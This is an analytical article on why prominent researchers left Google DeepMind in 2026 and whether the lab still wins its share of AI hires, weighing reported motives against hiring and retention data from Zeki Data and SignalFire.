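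Where its leaders went makes little difference to Gemini in the short run. Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had led the technical work together, and all three announced their exits within seven weeks. Peter J. Liu, a former Google researcher, wrote on X that "the Gemini leadership left" and predicted that more people would follow. He later deleted the post, which Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes along with other gloomy reactions from outside the company.

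Liu's description leaves out Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, who took over from Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years, started its deep learning team and helped create the program that learned to play Atari games. A source told Axios that he had been more formally involved in recent model releases than Hassabis. Gemini still had an experienced person in charge, but he had to replace all three people who had led the technical work.

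### Resignations over military work

Some people left in protest rather than for a better offer. In April, Google signed a deal that allows the Pentagon to use its AI, and Axios reported that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over it. The article does not name them or say where they went. Some may since have joined a rival, but these resignations are poor evidence about which company wins a bidding contest for talent, because the employees might have left without another job.

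Fortune's August list of departures also includes two long-serving researchers, Lasse Espeholt and Wojciech Czarnecki, who is now chief technology officer at a company called Fundamental. Fortune doesn't say when either of them left. Others surely left without making the news, since reporters mostly write about researchers whose names their readers might recognize.

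## Why did they leave, and what did Google do to keep people?

Most of the nine researchers have said little in public about why they left. Kahn wrote on June 23 that neither Shazeer nor Jumper had given a reason. In the post that Quartz quotes, Shazeer called it a "difficult decision to move on" and praised both his old team and his new one. In August, Nolan revisited both exits in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) and *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), without an explanation from either man. Silver and Dean have described what they want to build, but that only partly explains why they had to leave Google to build it.

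The silence may not mean much. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, made public the lab's contract for researchers. One clause bars them for life from sharing negative opinions of DeepMind, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). If Jumper signed the same terms, he would have taken a legal risk by complaining. Staff challenged the clause, and *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported on November 5 that Google would ease the terms for new hires. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) described a reversal that also covers former staff, and Steinhorn wrote in December that the company was still looking at how to amend existing contracts.

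Much of the evidence about motives therefore comes from colleagues. Nolan spoke to three current employees and one former employee for the first article, and to three current and two former employees for the second. She names none of them and does not say whether the two groups overlap. This is a small sample from a lab with about 1,200 staff in London alone. Employees who agree to talk to a reporter about a bad year are probably unhappier than average, and they may be guessing when they explain why someone else left.

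### Money and the rush to join before a listing

The staff who spoke to Nolan said engineers were rushing to join labs that had not yet gone public, hoping the shares would make them very rich. One described "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs". The timing fits their account, since in June Kahn expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to list within months, and IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* notes that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were already advising on OpenAI's listing.

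A made-up example shows why a smaller grant can be the better offer. Suppose a researcher can have $10 million in Alphabet shares or $6 million in shares of a private lab that is about to list, both vesting over four years. Alphabet's shares rise 40% in that time, so its grant ends up worth $14 million. The lab's shares have an even chance of rising fivefold or halving, so its grant ends up worth either $30 million or $3 million, an average of $16.5 million. The lab's offer is worth more on average, but half the time the researcher gets about a fifth of what Google would have paid. A researcher who already has a few million dollars can take that risk more comfortably.

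The advantage depends on getting the shares at the old price. Suppose the lab's shares rise fivefold by the time it lists. A researcher who joins the next week with a $6 million grant gets a fifth as many shares as the earlier recruit. If the price then rises 40% over four years, like Alphabet's, the grant will be worth $8.4 million, and Google's $10 million is the better offer again.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its recruiters have lost this part of their pitch. Its shares may still rise faster than Alphabet's, but anyone who believes that can now buy them without working there. The listing should also affect Anthropic's current employees. Those with unvested pre-listing shares have a strong reason to stay until the shares vest. After that they will be rich and able to sell, and some may be easier for Google to hire. Two weeks after the listing, it was too early to see either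 effect in hiring data.

Kahn doubts that money explains the two most famous departures. He thinks Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal, so another fortune would probably change little for him. Kahn had interviewed Jumper many times over four years and did not think money was his main motivation. He thought Jumper would have left only for a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, and called that "much worse news" for Google. Google can match almost any salary, but it can't easily change a scientist's opinion of where the best work is being done.

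This is a judgement of character rather than evidence about the decision, and Kahn says he doesn't know Shazeer. He also distinguishes being rich from having wealth that lasts for generations, which the listings might bring. Adler and Pritzel are less famous and had not sold a start-up to Google, so money may explain their leaving better than it explains his, but that is a guess from their circumstances.

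Founders can also get rich. After Ineffable Intelligence's first funding round, Silver and any other earlier shareholders held shares worth around $4 billion on paper. The large cash offers that staff attributed to Meta and Microsoft do not explain any of the nine exits, because none of the nine went to either company, though less prominent colleagues did go to Meta.

### Publishing rules and new assignments

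DeepMind attracted many of its scientists by letting them work on open questions and publish the answers. In April 2025, as Nolan recounts, the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers that it considered strategically sensitive. Researchers found it harder to publish work that revealed a commercially valuable technique or exposed a weakness in a Google product. The lab wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from Google's research, as they had from the transformer. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field.

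AI research moves fast enough that another group may publish the same idea within six months and get the credit. That matters most to researchers who may want to return to a university or raise money for a company, because outsiders judge them by their papers.

The best first-hand account is from Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google for Anthropic in 2025. In *career update*, a post on his website, he wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years. He thinks scientific papers should be written for scientists, without public-relations puff or lawyerly hedging, and said the leaders of his lab at Google did not share his beliefs. He felt he could not effectively do the work he considered most important. His account deserves more weight than an anonymous colleague's theory because he is explaining his own decision under his own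 name.

But his case may not be typical. A security researcher's main results are often flaws in products, which the Financial Times said had become hard to publish. Someone who trains large models would gain much less freedom to publish by moving, because OpenAI and Anthropic also keep secret most details of how they train their best models. The publication rules are therefore a poor explanation for Shazeer's move to OpenAI.

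Tom Hurd of Zeki Data told Nolan that DeepMind's position in the hiring market worsened around the time the rules tightened. Meta made its enormous offers and Anthropic grew fastest in the same period, so the timing alone cannot show which of the three mattered.

Researchers also lost some control over what they worked on. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors over the preceding year. Some went to Gemini projects, while others moved to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs. By August, 13 of the paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

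This complaint only partly fits Adler and Pritzel. They had moved from proteins to Gemini, but then they chose Anthropic, whose main product is also a language model. They may not have minded the change of subject, or they may have expected Anthropic to let them return to biology. The complaint fits Silver better, because a lab organized around Gemini was unlikely to make his "superlearner" its first priority.

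The departure of Dean's group is harder to explain this way. Google backed Discovery Loop, so it evidently did not object to the research. The founders may have wanted to run a small company or to make decisions without asking anyone, but neither motive would show that Google had restricted their work.

### Overwork, bureaucracy and trailing in coding

Kahn wrote that current and former employees routinely describe Google DeepMind's culture as bureaucratic, sometimes almost sclerotic, and highly risk-averse. Shazeer seems to have made the same complaint before he left in 2021, so it may apply to him more than to most people. Alphabet's defenders reply that a company with billions of users and large profits cannot take the risks a start-up can. Kahn accepts that Alphabet can settle for models that roughly match everyone else's, since it can put them in front of so many people. But he does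 not think the best researchers want to work at a company that settles for that.

One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". The engineer said people work so hard because they feel they have to catch up, but that "constant crunch time" usually doesn't work well and burns people out. Everyone Nolan interviewed for that article said that having to catch up twice in less than five years had hurt morale.

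Three engineers blamed the delays to Google's next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, on the company's failure to prioritize coding. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. By the time the lab noticed, the engineer said, months had passed and the problem had become political. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, suggested another reason in a post that Axios quotes. He thinks Hassabis considers other research, such as models of the physical world, more important to his long-term goal, even if it helps Google less in the current competition.

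Google answered several of these points, though nothing it said contradicted the engineer's account of 60-hour weeks. A spokesperson told Nolan that AI was intensely competitive and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work. The company admitted it needed to improve at coding and agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) and said its teams were focused on that. It said of the departures that people regularly move between technology companies, and that it wanted to attract those who shared DeepMind's mission.

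Long hours are a better explanation for leaving the industry than for joining OpenAI or Anthropic, which are in the same race and unlikely to offer shorter hours. Google being behind is a more convincing reason, especially for Jumper and Adler if both were on the coding project, as Bloomberg reported. Axios linked the fierce competition for researchers to a belief among many AI developers that AGI is near, though it did not quote anyone who said they had moved for this reason. The link is plausible, because a researcher who expects AGI in three years rather than 20 may feel that two years of catching up would mean missing the most important work of their career.

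Some staff also complained about who was in charge. One engineer told Nolan that Google co-founder Sergey Brin was "incredibly hands-on", but that they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. A former employee said Hassabis was "known but not seen". Google replied that he was often in the London office, worked hours that covered both London and California, and regularly visited the headquarters in Mountain View.

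Staff in London had also heard rumors for months that power was moving to California, and one engineer said the company had slowly been shifting reporting lines away from Hassabis. Google disputes that power was shifting and says he and much of the leadership will stay in London. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel were all based there and left before the August reorganization, so it can't have been their reason for leaving, although the rumors might have been. Nolan does not report that any of the three complained about power moving to California.

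### The Pentagon agreement

A different group left because of the military use of AI. In 2018, after staff protested a defense contract called Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise from its published principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed an agreement that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

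Other AI companies signed too. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) counts seven AI companies with such agreements, including OpenAI. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider, according to Nolan. Fortune (2026) had put the number at more than 600 in May. The signers were worried about the same two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the restrictions in Google's contract "meaningless weasel words" and publicly said he felt "incredibly ashamed".

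Alex Turner resigned in June after more than two years on the lab's AI safety team, and said the Pentagon deal was the trigger. He had spent months arguing against such work inside the company and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean. Liguori followed in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through the grid more efficiently. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. She also objected to Project Nimbus, a contract of about $1.2 billion for Google and Amazon to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Breese quotes her describing her own project as "building the nice face of the devil". According to Google, the services it provides to Israel are not meant for classified or very sensitive military uses.

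Turner and Liguori both explained publicly why they left, so their motives are unusually clear. Liguori's letter to colleagues raised concerns beyond military work. She no longer believed that Google's technology would do more good than harm, and she thought racing to release AI agents in the present state of the world was a terrible idea. Higher pay probably would not have kept her.

It is unclear whether any of the nine left on principle. Principle can hardly explain why Shazeer chose OpenAI, which had signed an agreement similar to Google's. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel went to Anthropic, the one large lab that had refused to sign one. Their move is consistent with an objection to Google's deal, but equally consistent with wanting to work on coding, return to biology, or get shares in Anthropic before it listed.

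### The London union bid

Other opponents of the deal stayed and tried to organize. In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind's London offices voted 98% in favor of asking management for union recognition. Only existing union members took part, so headlines saying that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionize overstated the result. The workers then wrote to management asking it to recognize both the Communication Workers Union and Unite.

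The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) lists workers' demands beyond better pay, including a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent body to oversee ethics. The statement traces the campaign to Google's 2025 decision to abandon its commitments on weapons and surveillance.

Management rejected voluntary recognition on May 19 but offered to talk through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. A spokesperson quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) called this "a standard next step". Reuters reported that the offer opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If talks fail, a union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can order an employer to recognize the union. A person familiar with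 the talks told Nolan that by August the two sides were arguing about which employees the union would represent.

As of December 1, Google had not recognized the unions and the staff had not yet voted, though Steinhorn wrote that a ballot would come soon. It would cover about 1,200 people. Since April 6, a union has needed only a simple majority of the votes cast to win, according to the British government's notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. Previously it also needed the support of 40% of the whole group, which here would have been 480 people. If 500 people vote now, 251 are enough. The organizers hope more than half will vote, presumably because management could more easily dismiss a union if most of the office had not voted.

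Even a clear win might not give the unions what they most want, a say over military work. Steinhorn reports DeepMind's legal argument that a union can negotiate over matters like holiday and hours, but not over which contracts the company takes. The spokesperson similarly described the unions' request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, which are also the standard scope of compulsory recognition in British law. Google could agree to discuss military work, but the unions would have to persuade it, and their main leverage would be that researchers are hard to replace. Liguori, who took part in the campaign before she resigned, said that AI systems need constant maintenance and that the labs could not withstand a strike, though she did not think one was close.

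In November, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit staff at its British offices, including King's Cross in London (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). A new law had just given unions the right to enter workplaces. The agreement does not commit Google to negotiate with anyone.

The employees organizing the union campaign probably don't plan to leave soon, since they would then have little reason to spend months on it. But if the vote fails, or succeeds and changes nothing, some of them may resign, as Liguori did. Steinhorn, whose article is sympathetic to the organizers, says DeepMind's human resources team is already so concerned about attrition that the lab has not laid anyone off in years.

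### Faster vesting, bonuses and non-compete clauses

Most of Google's known efforts to keep people concern pay. Kahn wrote that after Meta and others began offering enormous packages, Google gave some DeepMind researchers special stock awards that vest faster than usual. The researchers receive a larger share of the stock each year, so a rival has to beat a higher annual figure.

The drawback is that employees later have less to lose by leaving. With an illustrative grant of $12 million, an employee who left after two years would give up $6 million on a four-year schedule but only $4 million on a three-year one. A rival could therefore replace the lost shares for a third less. Google can fix this with a new grant each year, but then it has to keep paying. Kahn thought that Shazeer and Jumper had probably both received the faster awards. If so, the awards did not keep either of them.

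Google has also paid retention bonuses, which employees normally receive only if they stay until an agreed date. One engineer told Nolan that some staff had received large ones, in cash or shares, and that Google had also raised pay earlier, when Meta was making aggressive offers. Nolan's sources said the money had not made up for the burnout. Their evidence is one-sided, because people who turn down Anthropic and stay at Google rarely tell a reporter, and Google has not published how many people took the money and stayed.

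In Britain, Google can also use non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a competitor for a set period after they leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used these clauses for some of its British staff, typically for six months but for up to a year for some senior researchers, and paid them during that time. British courts enforce the clauses only if they go no further than is reasonable to protect the business. California does not enforce them, so Google cannot use them to restrict researchers in Mountain View.

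A year's delay can seriously damage a rival's plans, because a researcher's knowledge of model training goes out of date quickly, and so does the project the rival wanted help with. A delay can also cost the researcher money. If a new employer sets the price of a share grant on the start date, someone who left DeepMind in June 2026 with a six-month clause would have started after Anthropic's listing and missed the pre-listing price.

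But a clause like this only delays someone who has already decided to leave. If Jumper, Adler and Pritzel had such clauses in their London contracts, they chose Anthropic anyway. The clauses may also hurt recruitment, because a new PhD with offers from London and San Francisco has to consider that the London job could mean sitting out a year of a very fast-moving field, even with pay.

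## Does Google win its fair share of hires?

Google DeepMind still hires more researchers and engineers than it loses, but by a much smaller margin than in 2023. In Europe it probably gets more than an equal share of hires, though a far smaller share than before, and it has lost many more people to Anthropic than it has hired from it. The most detailed figures come from Zeki Data, Tom Hurd's British firm. Nolan published Zeki's analysis on August 27, 2026, two months after Hassabis spoke at Cannes.

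### What Zeki Data counted

Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. It counted people who do research or advanced engineering, such as research scientists and machine learning engineers. It also counted anyone called a "member of technical staff", a title some AI labs give to both researchers and engineers. It left out managers, executives, interns, and anyone in a customer-facing or non-technical job.

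Shazeer, Jumper and Vinyals were all vice presidents, so Zeki may not have counted them. Its figures are a better guide to the many less famous people a lab needs than to the stars whose departures made the news.

Public information has gaps, and Nolan notes that Zeki may have undercounted. The errors may also make DeepMind look slightly better than it should, because people usually announce a new job quickly, while someone in London sitting out a paid non-compete period has little reason to update a profile. Outsiders can't check the numbers because the dataset is proprietary. In a press release for an earlier report, Zeki Data (2025) called it the most accurate data of its kind "ever created", but the company has a commercial interest in saying so. Google did not respond when Nolan asked for comment.

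### Two arrivals for each departure

In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people in these roles for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. The table compares this ratio with Zeki's figures for three rivals.

| Lab | People hired for each one who left | Period of that ratio | Average yearly growth in headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
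| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

A ratio of two still means growth. If 100 people leave and 200 join, the lab has 100 more people than before.

The ratio can't show whether hiring fell or exits rose. Suppose 1,200 people joined in 2023 and 100 left. The ratio would drop to two if 1,200 people still joined but 600 left, and the lab would have a serious problem keeping its staff. It would also drop to two if 100 people still left but only 200 joined. The lab would be hiring much less, but people would be no keener to leave than before. Nolan's article does not give the counts that would settle this.

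The growth figures give a little evidence that the fall in the ratio is partly a fall in hiring. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, puts yearly attrition among engineers at about 9% across twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet. If DeepMind loses people at that rate and hires two for each one who leaves, it grows by 9% a year. To keep growing by 27% at the same ratio, it would have to lose 27% of its staff every year. That is hard to believe, so the lab's growth has probably slowed to well below its average. A slowdown that large would be difficult to explain by departures alone, so hiring has probably fallen.

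The first and last quarters in the comparison are also unusual. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, the first month of the quarter in which Zeki found 12 arrivals per departure. Brain's researchers became Google DeepMind employees, and anyone counting from public profiles could easily have mistaken them for new hires. Nolan doesn't say whether Zeki allowed for this. If it did not, the real ratio was lower than 12 and the decline since then was less steep. Zeki also compiled its data in August, before the third quarter of 2026 ended.

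The merger could also have inflated the 27% growth figure. Growth of 27% a year for four years multiplies staff by 2.6. If the merger alone had increased the lab's staff by 50%, ordinary hiring would account for growth of only about 15% a year.

### Why young labs have high ratios

Much of Anthropic's ratio of 22 is a result of growth rather than how happy its staff are. Suppose two labs each start with 100 employees and lose ten a year. If the first grows by 27%, it has to hire 37 people, or 3.7 for each departure. If the second grows by 152%, it has to hire 162, or about 16 for each departure, even though its staff are no more loyal. A fast-growing lab also has many employees who arrived in the last few months, and people rarely quit a job that quickly.

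OpenAI's ratio of hires to departures is more revealing because it is low for a lab growing so fast. With ten departures a year for every 100 employees, growth of 97% would produce a ratio of nearly 11, but Zeki found 5.7. For both of Zeki's figures to hold, about 21 people would have to leave in a year for every 100 on staff at the start, and about 118 would have to join. The same calculation for Anthropic gives about seven departures. These estimates are rough because the growth rates seem to be averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025, but the gap between the two labs is wide.

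DeepMind's ratio covers a later period than the others, which makes it look worse. By mid-2026, Google's staff were describing a rush to join labs that had not yet gone public. That rush probably increased DeepMind's exits, and rivals' 2025 figures would not include any similar effect on them. A fair comparison needs DeepMind's 2025 ratio, which Nolan does not report. If the ratio fell fairly steadily from 12, it was above two in 2025 and might have matched or beaten Meta's.

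### The lost lead in Europe

Hurd told Nolan that DeepMind "had the crown in Europe forever." In 2022–23, it accounted for 49% of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, the sharpest drop Zeki found for a major lab in any region.

DeepMind is probably hiring fewer people in Europe, its home region, than it used to, although a company's share can also fall because everyone else is hiring more. Zeki found that hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022. If Europe grew at that rate for three years, these companies hired 186 people there at the end for every 100 at the start. DeepMind would have hired 49 of the 100 and about 35 of the 186, a drop of nearly 30%. To hire as many people as before with 18.6% of the total, it would have needed the regional market to grow by about 38% a year. That is possible,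 because several rivals that barely recruited in Europe in 2022 now recruit there.

It isn't clear which companies gained most. According to Zeki's analysis, Anthropic and the French lab Mistral AI did. Hurd emphasized Microsoft and Meta, with OpenAI and Anthropic "on the side". In both accounts, DeepMind lost its position to several companies at once.

The lower figure is still respectable. If Zeki measured shares among the ten companies it tracks, an equal share would be 10%, and DeepMind was getting nearly twice that. A lab making half of all the hires on a continent had very little competition, and it was unlikely to keep that share once competitors opened offices there.

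DeepMind opened a research lab in Singapore in November 2025. Local companies such as ByteDance, Sakana AI and Sarvam AI are gaining share in Asian markets where, according to Zeki, the established labs had invested too little.

### Where people went and what they worked on

Of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months before Zeki's count, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, some to found companies. Hurd said many more than usual were doing this and taking friends with them.

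DeepMind gains two people for every one it loses, and 39% of those who leave go to OpenAI or Anthropic. It can easily replace them in number, but Zeki's published findings don't cover where the new people come from. They could be mostly senior people from other labs or mostly new graduates, so we can't tell whether DeepMind is replacing the experience it loses. For a claim about winning top talent, this is the most important gap in the data.

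Zeki also compared the specialties of the people who left in those twelve months with those of the people who joined. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text, made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. Nolan calls this a net loss, but it is a loss only in percentage terms, because more people joined than left. If 100 people left and 200 joined, for example, the lab would lose about 19 of these specialists and gain about 31. Their number would fall only if DeepMind hired fewer than 1.23 people for each one who left (19.2 divided by 15.6), and its ratio was well above that even in the weakest quarter Nolan mentions.

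The percentages do show that DeepMind's hiring is tilted away from the specialty where it is losing people. That matters because the company's most urgent problem is a language model that trails its rivals at coding. The lab also lost ground in computer vision. It gained in robotics, where it competes with Nvidia for people, and in machine learning for science. The gain in science is a little surprising, given Kahn's impression in June that science had become less of a priority.

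The AlphaFold2 team has lost an ordinary number of people. Zeki found that 13 of the paper's 29 named authors had left about five years after its publication in July 2021. SignalFire (2025) found that 78% of DeepMind's hires were still there after two years. If people kept leaving at that rate, 54% would remain after five years, or about 16 of the 29, which is how many did remain. One could object that a team whose work won a Nobel Prize should hold together better than a random group of new hires. Even so, the departures matter more because of who left, starting with Jumper, than because of how many did.

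### An earlier measurement, from 2025

SignalFire's figure comes from its May 2025 report, which gives the best picture of DeepMind before the exits of 2026. The firm used LinkedIn profiles to calculate each lab's retention rate, the share of hires still there after two years. Anthropic kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Meta's figure covers the whole company, because its AI group has no separate LinkedIn page.

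On this measure, DeepMind was nearly the best lab in the industry. Its gap with Anthropic is too small to mean much. If Anthropic had hired 150 people in the period, for example, three more of them leaving would have closed the gap.

However, TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says the figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, so their two years ended before Meta began making its enormous offers in the summer of 2025. Most of them also joined before the merger, when Google Brain's staff would normally have listed Google as their employer. The 78% therefore probably describes the old, London-centered DeepMind better than it describes the lab Hassabis was talking about. Non-competes may have raised it slightly, since some engineers waiting one out on full pay may have kept the lab on their profiles.

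SignalFire's other finding is much worse for Google. For each engineer who left Anthropic for DeepMind, nearly 11 left DeepMind for Anthropic. The ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic was eight to one, also in Anthropic's favor.

DeepMind's size explains some of the 11-to-one ratio. SignalFire writes that engineers were 11 times "more likely" to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse, which sounds like a rate per employee. But it also attributes part of the result to DeepMind's larger and more settled staff, which makes sense only if it counted people. In that case, size alone could account for the ratio only if DeepMind had been 11 times as large as Anthropic. Anthropic was also growing much faster, so it had more jobs to offer. Even a generous allowance for both size and growth probably wouldn't reduce the ratio to an even exchange.

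The two findings are compatible because a lab can keep nearly four-fifths of its new hires for two years and still lose more people to one rival than it hires from them. If the old ratio still held in 2026, then for every 100 people leaving DeepMind and about 200 joining, 25 would leave for Anthropic and only two or three would come from it.

SignalFire published a new edition on June 22, 2026, the day before Hassabis's interview. It doesn't update either finding, because it treats six labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Cohere) as one group and gives no retention rates or flows for individual labs.

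### Who joined Google

The best-known arrival of the summer was Barret Zoph. *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026) reports that he said on August 26 he was joining Google DeepMind as vice president of research. Zoph had spent six years at Google Brain, where he helped start neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs for a neural network and learns which ones work. He left for OpenAI in 2022 and ran post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (机器之心, 2026) credits him and John Schulman, among others, with building that process for ChatGPT.

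Google wants Barret Zoph for work similar to that of Shazeer, whose job was to improve Gemini's reasoning before he left. IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Zoph would bring his expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training to the Gemini team.

Zoph's return is weaker evidence of Google's appeal than it first appears, because he was apparently free when Google hired him. He had left OpenAI in June, for reasons neither side explained, only five months into his second stay there. He had been running the business that sells to companies, not doing research. Hiring him is different from persuading someone to leave a good job at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* nevertheless reads the move as a sign that Google can still attract people back, and says this was not obvious two years earlier. But Google had brought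 back Shazeer almost exactly two years earlier, in a deal reported at $2.7 billion, and nobody has reported a deal of that size for Zoph.

Several of Google's other prominent recruits of recent years came through licensing-and-hiring deals, so their moves are weak evidence of where researchers go without such a deal. Evidence about other hires is limited, because reporters rarely write about unknown new hires and Google has not said how many people it recruits from rival labs.

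On Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025) in July, Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik asked how Google was doing at attracting and keeping AI talent. Pichai replied that he looked at both retention and new hires and that "both are healthy". He conceded that individual cases make headlines but said the company was doing very well when it looked closely at the numbers, which he did not share. His answer is consistent with SignalFire's retention figure from two months before, and he has legal reasons not to mislead investors. But "healthy" could describe a ratio of ten or a ratio of two.

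A year later, and a month after Shazeer and Jumper announced their exits, no analyst raised the subject. AllMind's transcript of the July 2026 call shows that they asked about chips, advertising and whether Gemini could stay at the frontier. Shmulik asked about computing capacity. The chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said research and development costs had risen 32% in a year, partly because of pay for AI talent, while revenue rose 24%. She also said the company would keep hiring in AI. The rise in costs shows that Google is spending heavily on researchers, but not whether it is hiring more of them or paying more to keep those it has.

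There is even less evidence about the contest for new PhDs, which Albergotti considers the most important. SignalFire reports in its 2026 edition that the twelve large technology companies hire about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019. The 2025 graduates of the 20 best American computer science programs were 45% less likely than the class of 2022 to take a job at one of these companies, and twice as many called themselves founders. But these figures mostly concern software engineers and group Alphabet with Apple, Netflix and Uber. A research lab could be hiring more new PhDs while its parent company hires far fewer graduates.

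### Other labs lose people too

Hassabis told Albergotti that people move a lot between all the leading labs, and he was right. Thinking Machines Lab is an extreme case. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started the company and took many of its first employees from OpenAI, 20 out of about 60 by a Reuters count cited in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). Zoph was a co-founder and its chief technology officer until he and Murati fell out in January 2026. She announced his exit, and 58 minutes later OpenAI announced it had rehired him, along with another co-founder, Luke Metz, and an early employee, Sam Schoenholz.

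Lilian Weng left in July, the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She said that being a co-founder was hurting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she too was going back to OpenAI. By late August, about a third of the founding team had left. Investors had valued the company at $12 billion, so the prospect of valuable private shares is evidently not enough to keep people.

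Meta spent more than anyone to hire researchers in 2025, but several of the hires it most wanted soon left, some for OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, lost its chief executive to Meta.

OpenAI wins many of these exchanges, but it also loses people quickly. Its product chief, the head of its video generator Sora, and the chief technology officer of its enterprise business all left on a single day in 2026. Earlier, it had reportedly offered staff more than $2 million in bonuses, and $20 million or more in additional shares, to keep them from joining Sutskever. SignalFire found that OpenAI's retention rate was 11 percentage points below DeepMind's, and Zeki's numbers imply that about a fifth of OpenAI's researchers and engineers leave in a year.

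On the older data, DeepMind was better than OpenAI at keeping staff but much slower at adding them. OpenAI has hired so many people that it has still grown at more than three times DeepMind's rate. Google's defenders can fairly say that losing people is normal at a frontier lab, but they would find it harder to explain why the two rivals that took Shazeer and Jumper have also been expanding much faster than DeepMind.

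Anthropic is the one large lab with no obvious problem of this kind. It had the highest retention rate in SignalFire's report and by far the highest ratio in Zeki's. However, a source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned that some new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission.

### How large a share would be fair?

If fair means in proportion to size, DeepMind won its fair share of hires for most of the period since 2022 but probably doesn't now. Its headcount grew by 27% a year, which Nolan compares with 23% for the sector. She describes the 23% as growth in hiring rather than headcount, but if the two are roughly comparable, DeepMind grew slightly faster than the sector. Its hiring had since fallen to about two people for each departure. To grow by 23% a year, a lab that loses 9% of its staff annually has to hire 32 people for every 100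 on its staff, or about 3.6 for each departure. A lab that loses 12%, the rate implied by SignalFire's retention figure for DeepMind, needs about 2.9.

DeepMind's result looks worse in a comparison with only OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose, for illustration, that DeepMind started with 1,000 researchers, OpenAI with 200 and Anthropic with 50, and that each grew at the rate Zeki found. After three years they would have about 2,050, 1,530 and 800. DeepMind would have made about a third of the three labs' net additions, which is an equal share among three, but its share of their combined staff would have fallen from 80% to 47%. Hassabis could accurately cite the first figure as evidence of winning a fair share, and a critic could accurately cite the second as evidence of a collapse.

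DeepMind is clearly doing worse than it did in the past. Oddities in the 2023 data might explain some of the decline in the ratio, but probably not a fall from 49% to 18.6% in Europe. However, if a "fair share" means what a good lab should expect in a competitive market, DeepMind's old share is a poor standard. DeepMind had that share because few other companies were trying to hire the same people.

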